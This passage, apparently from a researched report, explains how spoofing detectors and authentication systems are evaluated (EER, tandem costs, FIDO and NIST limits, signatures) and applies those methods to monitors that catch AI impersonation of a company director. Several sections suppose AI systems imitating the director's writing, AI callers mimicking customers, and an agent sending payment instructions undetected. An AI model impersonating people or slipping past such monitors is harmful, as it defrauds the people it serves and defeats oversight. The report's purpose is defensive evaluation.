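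From 2019, the ASVspoof organisers ranked most detectors by their effect on a verifier instead of by their EER, partly because missing a fake does little harm if the verifier will reject it anyway. In the 2019 data, a voice-conversion system labelled A18 was among the hardest for detectors to catch, but the verifier's EER against it was only 2.38%. A detector's own EER counts a missed A18 fake the same as a missed clone that regularly fools the verifier. *t-EER* cites earlier work in which the detector that performed best on its own didn't always protect the verifier best.

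Suppose a bank's verifier makes 3% of each kind of error with real people and accepts 40% of cloned voices. The bank puts a detector in front of it that has an error rate of 2% on both real and cloned voices. A caller must pass both checks. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Error | Verifier alone | Detector, then verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the right person | 3% | 4.9% |
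| Accepting another person | 3% | 2.9% |
| Accepting a cloned voice | 40% | 0.8% |

The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) extends the earlier expected-cost formula to these three rates, each with its own cost and assumed share of attempts. ASVspoof 5 set the assumed shares at 94.05% genuine attempts, 0.95% attempts by other people and 5% fakes, and set the cost of a false acceptance at ten times that of a false rejection. With those values, the cost per attempt is 0.231 for the verifier alone and 0.053 with the detector.

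Whether the detector helps depends on the assumed attack rate. If other people still make 0.95% of the attempts and fewer than about 0.5% of attempts are fakes, adding the detector makes the overall result worse, because the extra rejections of real customers outweigh the fakes it stops. Bonastre and colleagues found that the EER of their own verifier rose from 2.5% to over 50% against the most effective fakes, but they consider this result too pessimistic unless one also takes into account how often such attacks happen.

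The contest organisers fixed the verifier and its threshold, and the teams supplied only the detectors. This made the entries comparable, but a bank with a different verifier could get a different ranking.

The tandem EER (t-EER) avoids the need to choose costs. A system with two thresholds has many settings at which it rejects the same share of genuine trials as it accepts of impostor trials, because a stricter detector can offset a more lenient verifier. Most of these settings depend on what share of the impostors are fakes. The concurrent t-EER is the error rate at the one pair of thresholds where the system rejects the right person, accepts other people and accepts fakes at the same rate. Changing the mix of impostors doesn't affect it, since both kinds get through equally often.

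The concurrent t-EER does not depend on an assumed attack rate, but it has the ordinary EER's other limitations. A company more worried about cloned voices than about colleagues' voices would want different thresholds. Wang, Delgado and colleagues report a lowest t-EER of 4.32% for ASVspoof 5, compared with the 0.13% that won the SASV challenge. The two measures differ, but much of the gap probably comes from ASVspoof 5's harder recordings and attacks.

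Both tandem measures need separate scores from a detector and a verifier, which a single integrated system doesn't produce. ASVspoof 5 therefore used the architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF), which needs only a final score. With the contest's assumptions, it is

a-DCF = 1.58 × FRR + 0.16 × FAR for other people + 0.84 × FAR for fakes.

A system that accepts everyone has an a-DCF of 1. The bank's verifier scores 0.39 alone and 0.09 with the detector. In ASVspoof 5, the organisers' verifier scored 0.69 without a detector, and the winning entry scored 0.076. The weights again depend on the assumed 5% attack rate, so a company that expects a different rate would have to recalculate them.

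The organisers ranked entries by their lowest possible cost, at a threshold chosen with the answers known. For detectors, they also calculated the actual cost at a threshold fixed in advance, which assumed that the scores were log-likelihood ratios. The winning detector among those allowed outside data had a lowest possible cost of 0.075 but an actual cost of 1. Its scores all lay between 0 and 1, above the fixed threshold of about −0.64, so it would have accepted every recording. Calibrating the scores could fix this without changing the EER. Among the entries with restricted training data, the third-ranked detector had the lowest actual cost because its scores were well calibrated.

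In all these measures, the error rate for fakes comes from the attacks in the test, so none can predict the error rate for a generator that doesn't exist yet. Assuming that 5% of attempts are attacks doesn't help predict how good those attacks will be.

*USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024) reports that the winning system's a-DCF ranged from 0.037 to 0.197 across the 16 attacks, which gives some idea of the uncertainty. The hardest attack was YourTTS, a ready-made system that can clone a voice without further training. A generator's age did not reliably predict how difficult its attack was. With restricted training data, the second-hardest attack for the same team's system was MaryTTS, which uses older methods.

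### New generators and everyday recordings

In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) calls fakes from a completely new kind of generator a fundamental problem for detectors. King also considers it unavoidable that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake. Recent tests suggest that outside the laboratory, these false alarms can be at least as serious a problem as new generators.

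Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, took a strong detector trained on the 2019 data and tested it on two other collections, In-the-Wild and part of the 2021 deepfake set. They kept the threshold that had made the two error rates equal on the 2019 data.

| Test recordings | EER | Genuine speech rejected at the old threshold | Fakes accepted at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
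| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.21% | about 0.2% | about 0.2% |
| ASVspoof 2021 deepfake | 7.92% | 33.9% | 0.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 11.18% | 78.7% | 0.3% |

In practice, the detector would have rejected nearly four out of five genuine recordings, although its EER of 11% suggests that it is mediocre but usable. It caught almost every fake, but genuine speech from new sources scored too low. The adaptive impostor in the earlier worked example caused the opposite failure, raising the FAR and leaving the FRR unchanged.

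Zhou and Wang then tried seven ways to correct the detector without labelled recordings. Three only rescaled the scores, which can't change the EER. One of these three still reduced false rejections on In-the-Wild from 78.7% to 47.3%, while raising false acceptances only to 1.5%. It treated the top quarter of scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, then set a new threshold between them.

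On the 2021 recordings, 96% of which were fake, the same correction made the detector accept everything. Most of the top quarter must have been fake, so the assumption behind the method was wrong. A company whose mail is 99.9% genuine would have the reverse problem, because nearly all the messages the method labelled fake would be real. Zhou and Wang recommend reporting the EER together with the error rates at a threshold carried over from the original test.

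Retraining on labelled examples can help more. Bonastre and colleagues describe software that disguises speakers' voices to protect their privacy. It raised the EER of a verifier that had not been trained on such voices from about 1% to 52%. After the verifier was retrained on similarly disguised voices, its EER was only 10.7%.

It is hard to tell from an EER whether the genuine recordings or the fakes are causing the trouble, because the two error rates are equal by definition. Kwok and colleagues separated the two influences in September 2025 by testing three detectors on every combination of nine kinds of genuine speech and 164 generators. The table shows the average EER over all the generators for some of the genuine speech:

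| Genuine speech | Wav2Vec-Conformer | Wav2Vec-TCM | Wav2Vec-SCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences, read aloud | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Clean audiobook recordings | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Meetings, with headset microphones | 11% | 14% | 7% |
| Celebrity interviews | 22% | 15% | 12% |

The fakes are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the genuine speech. The news sentences come from the VCTK collection, which also supplied the genuine half of the 2019 ASVspoof data. All three detectors had trained on that data, so the 1% measures how well they do on a familiar kind of recording.

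Kwok and colleagues also report the EER for the hardest generator, since an attacker can choose which one to use. Averaged over the nine kinds of genuine speech, this worst-case EER was 87%, 86% and 64% for the three detectors. For interviews, one detector's EER reached 99%, so it scored nearly all of one generator's fakes as more likely to be genuine than nearly all the real interviews. Reversing its decisions would have separated those fakes from the real interviews almost perfectly. The detector may have been responding to background noise or recording quality, which can differ greatly between a real interview in a public place and a clean synthetic voice.

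The worst cases also show why Kwok and colleagues object to pooling. A generator that supplies only a few recordings has little influence on a pooled EER, even if it fools the detector every time.

### What carries over to messages and agents

A message monitor also faces both ordinary people and AI systems, so its tester could report the same three EERs. A separate FAR for each AI system would still be more informative. The tester should also vary the director's genuine messages, because the monitor could reject ones typed on a phone, just as the speech detectors rejected interviews.

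The experiment with silence is easy to adapt to written messages. A tester can score messages by a single trivial feature, such as their length or the type of apostrophe, and calculate the EER. A low EER means the real and imitated messages differ in a way that probably has more to do with how the tester collected them than with who wrote them. The same check would suit tests of AI agents, because testers often record people and agents with different software.

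Liu and colleagues also point out that the contests used only recordings that were entirely real or entirely fake. Replacing a single word in a real recording can reverse its meaning, and such edits are harder to detect. An attacker could similarly change the account number in an old recorded payment instruction.

The low error rates carry over less well to text. Zhou and Wang's detector analyses about four seconds of sound at a time, or 64,600 numbers, and cloning software has to get all of them right. A ten-word approval has perhaps 50 characters, and an AI system can easily choose the ones the director would have typed. Text also lacks the faint distortions that speech generators can leave in a recording. Agents' clicks and keystrokes are closer to speech in this respect, because automation software can leave traces in them, at least until someone changes the software.

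The contests also treat every synthetic voice as an attack, but a message monitor can't treat all machine-written text as an attack if the director uses an AI assistant.

Even ASVspoof 5 doesn't measure what a fully adaptive impostor could do. The volunteers tuned their clones against practice detectors, and the teams then built new detectors that the clones had never been tested against. The volunteers couldn't revise their clones in response, which the attacker in Mor and colleagues' game can do. A company could get closer to that game by finishing its monitor first, then giving testers a limited number of attempts to get past it.

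## What reviews of practice, standards and field records show

Unlike the ASVspoof teams, researchers who propose a new authentication system usually choose their own data and measures. Sugrim and colleagues found no common way of reporting results in the 35 publications they reviewed, which came out between 2016 and 2018 in leading security, computing and pattern-recognition venues. They counted how often four problems occurred:

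- 23 publications used unbalanced data, often because the researchers recruited a group and treated one member as the genuine user and everybody else as an impostor.
- 17 left out settings of the learning algorithm that other researchers would need to rebuild the system.
- 11 relied on single figures that hid which kind of error the system made.
- 7 made the misleading comparisons mentioned earlier, using the EER or a similar summary.

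Unbalanced data can inflate a system's accuracy, the share of all its decisions that are correct. Sugrim and colleagues showed this with one scoring method and 2,000 measurements. The best possible accuracy was about 60% when half the measurements came from genuine users and about 90% when a tenth did, because a system that rejected nearly everyone would then usually be right. The ROC curve hardly changed, so the EER wouldn't have changed much either, which is an advantage over accuracy.

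In slides for a talk on the same work, Sugrim and colleagues report that 36 of 38 proposed systems had some flaw in their performance reporting. The paper lists only 35 publications, and neither document explains the difference. Some publications may have proposed more than one system, or the researchers may have changed their selection. The paper doesn't give the number of publications with at least one problem, but based on its four counts, that number must be between 23 (if the problems overlapped as much as possible) and 35. The slides' figure is plausible, but the paper's counts aren't enough to confirm it.

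The slides also differ from the paper on the comparison described earlier, in which a signature system had a lower EER than Touchalytics but accepted fewer genuine attempts at an FAR of 10%. In the slides, the better system at that FAR recognises people by how they type a password. It has an EER of 19.8% and accepts 77.6% of genuine attempts. The typing system is also the choice in the paper's case study, so the name Touchalytics in the paper's shorter example is probably a mistake. The typing system would be the worst of the three for an operator who could tolerate an FAR of 30% or more.

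### Score histograms beside the ROC curve

Sugrim and colleagues recommend publishing a histogram of the scores with the ROC curve. The tester divides the range of scores into equal intervals, counts the genuine and impostor trials in each, and plots the two sets of counts separately. The researchers advise leaving the counts unscaled so that readers can see whether the test data were unbalanced.

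The ROC curve can be reconstructed approximately from the histogram, but the histogram can't be recovered from the curve, which leaves out the scores. A small change in the threshold can therefore affect two systems with the same curve very differently. If most scores lie close to the threshold, moving it slightly changes many decisions, and a company that copied a published threshold could get quite different error rates from the published ones.

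Histograms could be even more useful for a message monitor, because a tester could draw one for each AI system. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations in Gupta and Ishihara's experiment would stand out from those of the five weaker models. A histogram would also show imitations that score too high because they overuse the director's favourite phrases.

A DET curve shows rare errors much more clearly than a histogram does. If a test has 30,000 impostor trials and an FAR of 0.01%, only three impostor scores reach the threshold, and their histogram bar would be almost invisible next to bars for thousands of trials. ISO/IEC's 2021 testing standard covers both kinds of plot and graphs of error rates against the threshold.

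Research on voice spoofing has similar reporting problems. For *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022), Khan, Malik and colleagues retrieved 150 papers from the literature up to April 2022. They found that developers typically tested a detector on only one of several data sets and used different measures, which made it hard to say which detector was best. One design had an EER of 4.07% on the 2019 ASVspoof data, but its developers hadn't tested it on replayed speech or on another data set. Khan and colleagues still used the EER, together with the tandem cost, in their own comparison. The organisers of the 2026 RADAR contest also ranked entries by EER.

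### Error rates at a fixed threshold

Standards for systems in use limit the two kinds of error separately at one fixed threshold, and don't limit the EER. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government agencies, require a false match rate of at most one in 10,000 in every demographic group and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. An earlier version allowed a false match rate of one in 1,000. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes the stricter limit to better technology and a wish to match other standards.

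One of those is the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). The alliance, an industry association that promotes alternatives to passwords, certifies biometric components for sign-in devices at four levels and separately certifies software that compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document. The table shows its limits next to NIST's.

| Programme | Ordinary impostors accepted | Genuine users rejected | Attacks accepted |
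|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 0.01% | 5% (recommended) | 7% (recommended) |
| FIDO level 1 | 1% | 7% | 15% for each kind |
| FIDO level 1+ | 0.01% | 5% | 15% for each kind |
| FIDO level 2 | 1% | 7% | 7% for each kind |
| FIDO level 2+ | 0.01% | 5% | 7% for each kind |
| FIDO selfie check, level 1 | 1% | 7% | 7% for each kind, 4% overall |
| FIDO selfie check, level 2 | 0.033% | 5% or 7% | 7% for each kind, 4% overall |

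The vendor chooses the threshold before a FIDO test, and the laboratory uses the same threshold for genuine users, ordinary impostors and attacks. For genuine users and ordinary impostors, the system passes only if the upper end of an 80% confidence interval for the error rate, and not just the average, is below the limit.

FIDO's document gives two conflicting sets of FAR limits for the four sign-in levels. Its summary table has the limits shown above, but a later passage sets 1% for levels 1 and 1+ and 0.01% for levels 2 and 2+. The summary table is almost certainly right, because levels 1 and 2 require only 25 test subjects, who form 300 pairs. Even if the system accepted no impostors in 300 independent trials, the 80% upper bound on the FAR would be about 0.5%, which is too high to confirm the later passage's 0.01% limit for level 2. The 245 subjects required for levels 1+ and 2+ form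 29,890 pairs, which would give a bound of about 0.005%.

If genuine and impostor scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, a system that just meets NIST's limits of 0.01% for false acceptances and 5% for false rejections has an EER of about 0.4%. On the same assumption, the monitor in the original worked example, with an EER of 6.7%, would have to reject 76% of the director's real messages to reach a FAR of 0.01%, and the best system in AuthBench would have to reject about 80% of genuine texts. Authorship verification is therefore far from meeting these limits, even against people who aren't imitating anyone.

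When a system accepts a match to any of several references, FIDO also limits the combined FAR to one in 10,000. If a phone accepts either of two enrolled fingers, its FAR roughly doubles. With B references that each have an FAR of f, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − f)^B, so a phone with an FAR of one in 50,000 per finger could enrol five fingers. A company's FAR would rise in the same way if it enrolled separate styles for the director's board reports, phone messages and assisted drafts, and accepted a message that matched any of them.

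### A separate limit for attacks

All these standards measure the ordinary FAR with zero-effort impostors. FIDO warns that this FAR doesn't show how a system performs against a dedicated attack, so its laboratories test attacks separately. They build 14 kinds of fake, such as a printed photograph or a mask, and the system has to stay within the limit for each kind.

For a message monitor, a kind of attack could be a particular AI system prompted in a particular way. LUAR's average acceptance rate in Gupta and Ishihara's experiment would meet a 7% limit, but its rate for Gemini 3 Pro, about a third, would exceed both of FIDO's limits for individual kinds of attack.

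ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) explains why a detector's average detection rate is an inadequate measure of security. Suppose ten kinds of fake are equally common in a test. One detector catches every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, so it catches 90% overall, while another catches 85% of each kind. ISO/IEC considers the first detector worse for security because an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get in every time. The first would be better only if something else prevented attackers from using that kind.

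The standard also warns against applying error rates from one set of fakes to another. Fingerprint forgers can vary the material, thickness, moisture and temperature of a fake, which gives tens of thousands of kinds. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the results still wouldn't apply to a new material. A message monitor has a similar problem, because anyone can change a prompt or download a new model.

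ISO/IEC's main measure of attack success is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attempts with one kind of fake that the whole system accepts. For each level of attacker skill and resources, testers report the IAPAR of the most successful kind of fake. A system can achieve an IAPAR of zero by rejecting everyone, so the 2023 edition added another measure, the sum of the IAPAR and the FRR at a fixed threshold. This sum is 100% for a system that either rejects everyone or accepts everyone.

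The earlier theoretical limit, FAR + FRR ≥ 1 − TV, sets a minimum for this same sum, with the attacks counted as the impostors. But a tester can measure the sum only for imitations that already exist.

### Why NIST requires a physical authenticator

NIST allows biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a security key or a phone that holds a secret key. Its first reason is that the false match rate doesn't account for active impersonation. It also says that biometric comparison is probabilistic, that compromised biometrics are hard to replace, and that biometrics aren't secret. Anyone can photograph a face or lift a fingerprint from an object, and a director's writing style isn't secret either.

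NIST's limits on repeated attempts show how much the system depends on the physical authenticator. A biometric system that can detect attacks may allow ten consecutive failed attempts before imposing a delay. If each attempt had a 7% chance of success, which is NIST's recommended limit, and attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 52% chance of getting in within ten tries. NIST requires the system to disable the biometric after 100 consecutive failures, and an attacker would almost certainly get in within that many tries. Attempts with the same fake aren't independent, so these figures probably overstate the risk. Even so, a biometric within the limit would probably be weak protection on its own. Requiring the director's phone as well means that an attacker can't simply try from another country.

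NIST forbids voice comparison. It lists the ban among its rules on detecting attacks and gives no reason, but voice cloning is a likely one, given how badly the verifier in the SASV challenge did against synthetic speech. FIDO, by contrast, has procedures for testing voice systems against attacks.

Both organisations also address injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera or microphone and sends data directly to the software. Zhao and colleagues submitted their random inputs this way. NIST recommends checking that the data came from a trustworthy sensor. FIDO's 2025 requirements made vendors of selfie checks document their protection against injection, and by early 2026 FIDO had extended injection requirements to sign-in components, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*. An international standard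 was then almost two years from completion.

These defences are hard to apply to writing. A face check can project coloured lights in a random order and test for their reflections, but no sensor observes the director writing an email.

### What a cryptographic signature proves

A digital signature is a value calculated from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the check succeeds, somebody or something with access to the private key signed the message, and it hasn't changed since. An AI system that copied the director's style perfectly still couldn't produce a valid signature without access to the key.

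The signature doesn't identify the author. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the same guidelines, describes control of a physical authenticator as proof of possession of a secret. Style and possession can therefore give opposite answers:

| Situation | Likely result of style check | Signature | Did the director approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director writes and signs | Accept | Valid | Yes |
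| An assistant drafts, and the director reads and signs | Possibly reject | Valid | Yes |
| Malware signs a copied style with the director's key | Possibly accept | Valid | No |
| A stranger copies the style without the key | Possibly accept | Missing | No |
| The director writes from a borrowed phone | Accept | Missing | Yes |

The malware case is the most worrying, because both checks can fail at once. NIST requires some authenticators to establish "authentication intent", for example by making the user press a button for each request, so that it is harder for malware to use the key without the owner's knowledge. An AI agent working on the director's laptop would face the same obstacle, as long as it couldn't operate the button.

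A person can still press the button without reading. In what NIST calls an authentication fatigue attack, an attacker sends repeated requests until the user approves one to make them stop. NIST therefore no longer accepts a method in which users only compare two codes and approve. Users must transfer a code from one device to the other, which shows that they are taking part in the session.

Even this proves only that the director took part in logging in. An agent or intruder could send a payment instruction later in the same session. A company could close this gap by requiring a signature on each instruction and displaying the amount and account number on the signing device. It should also put a one-time number in each instruction, because otherwise somebody could resend an old approval and its signature would still be valid.

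If the director loses their key, the company needs another way to recognise them. NIST rules out email for delivering authentication codes and restricts the use of the telephone network, partly because an attacker may be able to move the victim's number to another phone. If staff telephone the director instead, they should call a number already on file and not rely on how the voice sounds.

### AI callers and checks during a call

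Company call centres have to make these decisions while a customer is waiting. *The agentic caller always rings at scale* (McConvey, July 2026) reports a warning from Reality Defender that AI callers can mimic legitimate customers, use up support capacity, and distort fraud and performance figures. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and its warning doesn't establish how often such calls happen or succeed.

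The point about distorted figures is still sound. When an AI impersonator passes verification, the call centre records it as a real customer and so overestimates how many real customers it has verified. A detector may also record a blocked attack when it rejects an AI assistant calling with a customer's permission.

*Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) reported in October that three vendors, Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop, were adding continuous detection of fraud and AI agents to live conversations. Checking throughout a call gives a detector more speech to analyse and may catch an impostor who takes over after the first check, but it also creates more chances for false alarms. If a detector checks once a minute, wrongly flags a genuine caller 2% of the time and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of genuine callers at least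 once in ten minutes. The operator therefore needs error rates for whole calls as well as for single checks.

### Successful impersonations have no label

A company that has run a monitor for a year cannot calculate the monitor's FAR from its records alone, because they don't show how many impersonations arrived or how many the monitor accepted. Rejected messages raise alarms, which staff can check with the director, but nobody checks the accepted ones. A successful impersonation therefore stays in the records as a genuine message unless it is later discovered.

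Discovering an impersonation can take years, as it did with Jamie Starbuck's emails. Impersonations used to steal money are more likely to be discovered than those used only to collect information, because someone eventually notices that the money is missing.

The impersonations people discover also tend to be the poorer ones. Suppose a company receives 100 crude imitations and 50 careful ones in a year. Staff check every alarm, so they correctly label every imitation the system rejects.

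| | Crude | Careful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonations received | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Accepted by the monitor | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Accepted and later discovered | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| True FAR | 2% | 50% | 18% |
| FAR according to the records | 2% | 17% | 5% |

The records contain 123 rejected impersonations and seven accepted ones, which gives an FAR of about 5%. The true figure is more than three times as high, and for the careful imitations it is 50%. The 20 undiscovered imitations could also end up in the next enrolment.

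Field records are much better for estimating the FRR. If the company telephones the director after every alarm, it learns which rejections were mistakes. Because impersonations are rare, it can use the total number of messages to approximate the number of genuine ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages, staff would find 1,998 false alarms. Dividing by 100,000 instead of the 99,900 genuine messages gives 1.998% instead of 2%.

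Checking a random sample of accepted messages would give an unbiased estimate of how many impersonations get through, but the sample would have to be very large. In the same example, the monitor accepts 97,904 messages, of which two are impersonations, so staff would have to check about 49,000 to expect to find one. Even if impostors improved until half of them got through, finding one would take about 2,000 checks. It would take less work to send the director a regular list of the instructions that staff have acted on. The director could then spot even a perfectly written forgery, but may overlook an entry or forget what they approved.

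ISO/IEC's testing standard includes operational evaluation, which measures a system in its real setting with its real users. But the standard leaves out deliberate attacks, so following it wouldn't by itself produce an FAR for real impostors.

### Planting test impersonations

A company can get some labelled impersonations by sending them itself. Testers write imitations of the director, send them to staff through the normal channels at random times and record what happens. A safeguard blocks any resulting payments. The share of these messages that the monitor accepts is the FAR for the testers' imitations at the threshold the company uses.

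Testers can also use planted messages to estimate how often people notice an impersonation that the monitor has missed. Suppose they send 200 careful imitations, the monitor accepts 100, and staff later report 20 of those, suggesting that staff discover about one in five. In the table above, staff discovered five careful imitations from real impostors, so the company could estimate that about 25 had got through, which is the true number.

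The calculation works only if real impersonations are as hard to notice as the planted ones. If staff notice only one in ten real impostors, five discoveries would correspond to about 50 successes. Discoveries are also so few that chance could easily double or halve the estimate.

ISO/IEC notes that different testers may get different success rates with the same kind of fake in laboratory tests, because the results depend so much on skill, knowledge and resources. It suggests assuming that the attacker always produces fakes of the best possible quality, which gives a guaranteed minimum detection rate for the fakes in the test. For a company, this means giving its testers the newest models, real samples of the director's email and several attempts at each message.

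Repeating the tests with each major model release would keep them reasonably current. But even if every planted message failed, the result would apply only to imitations like the testers'. An impostor with a better method or a more revealing set of the director's emails could succeed much more often.
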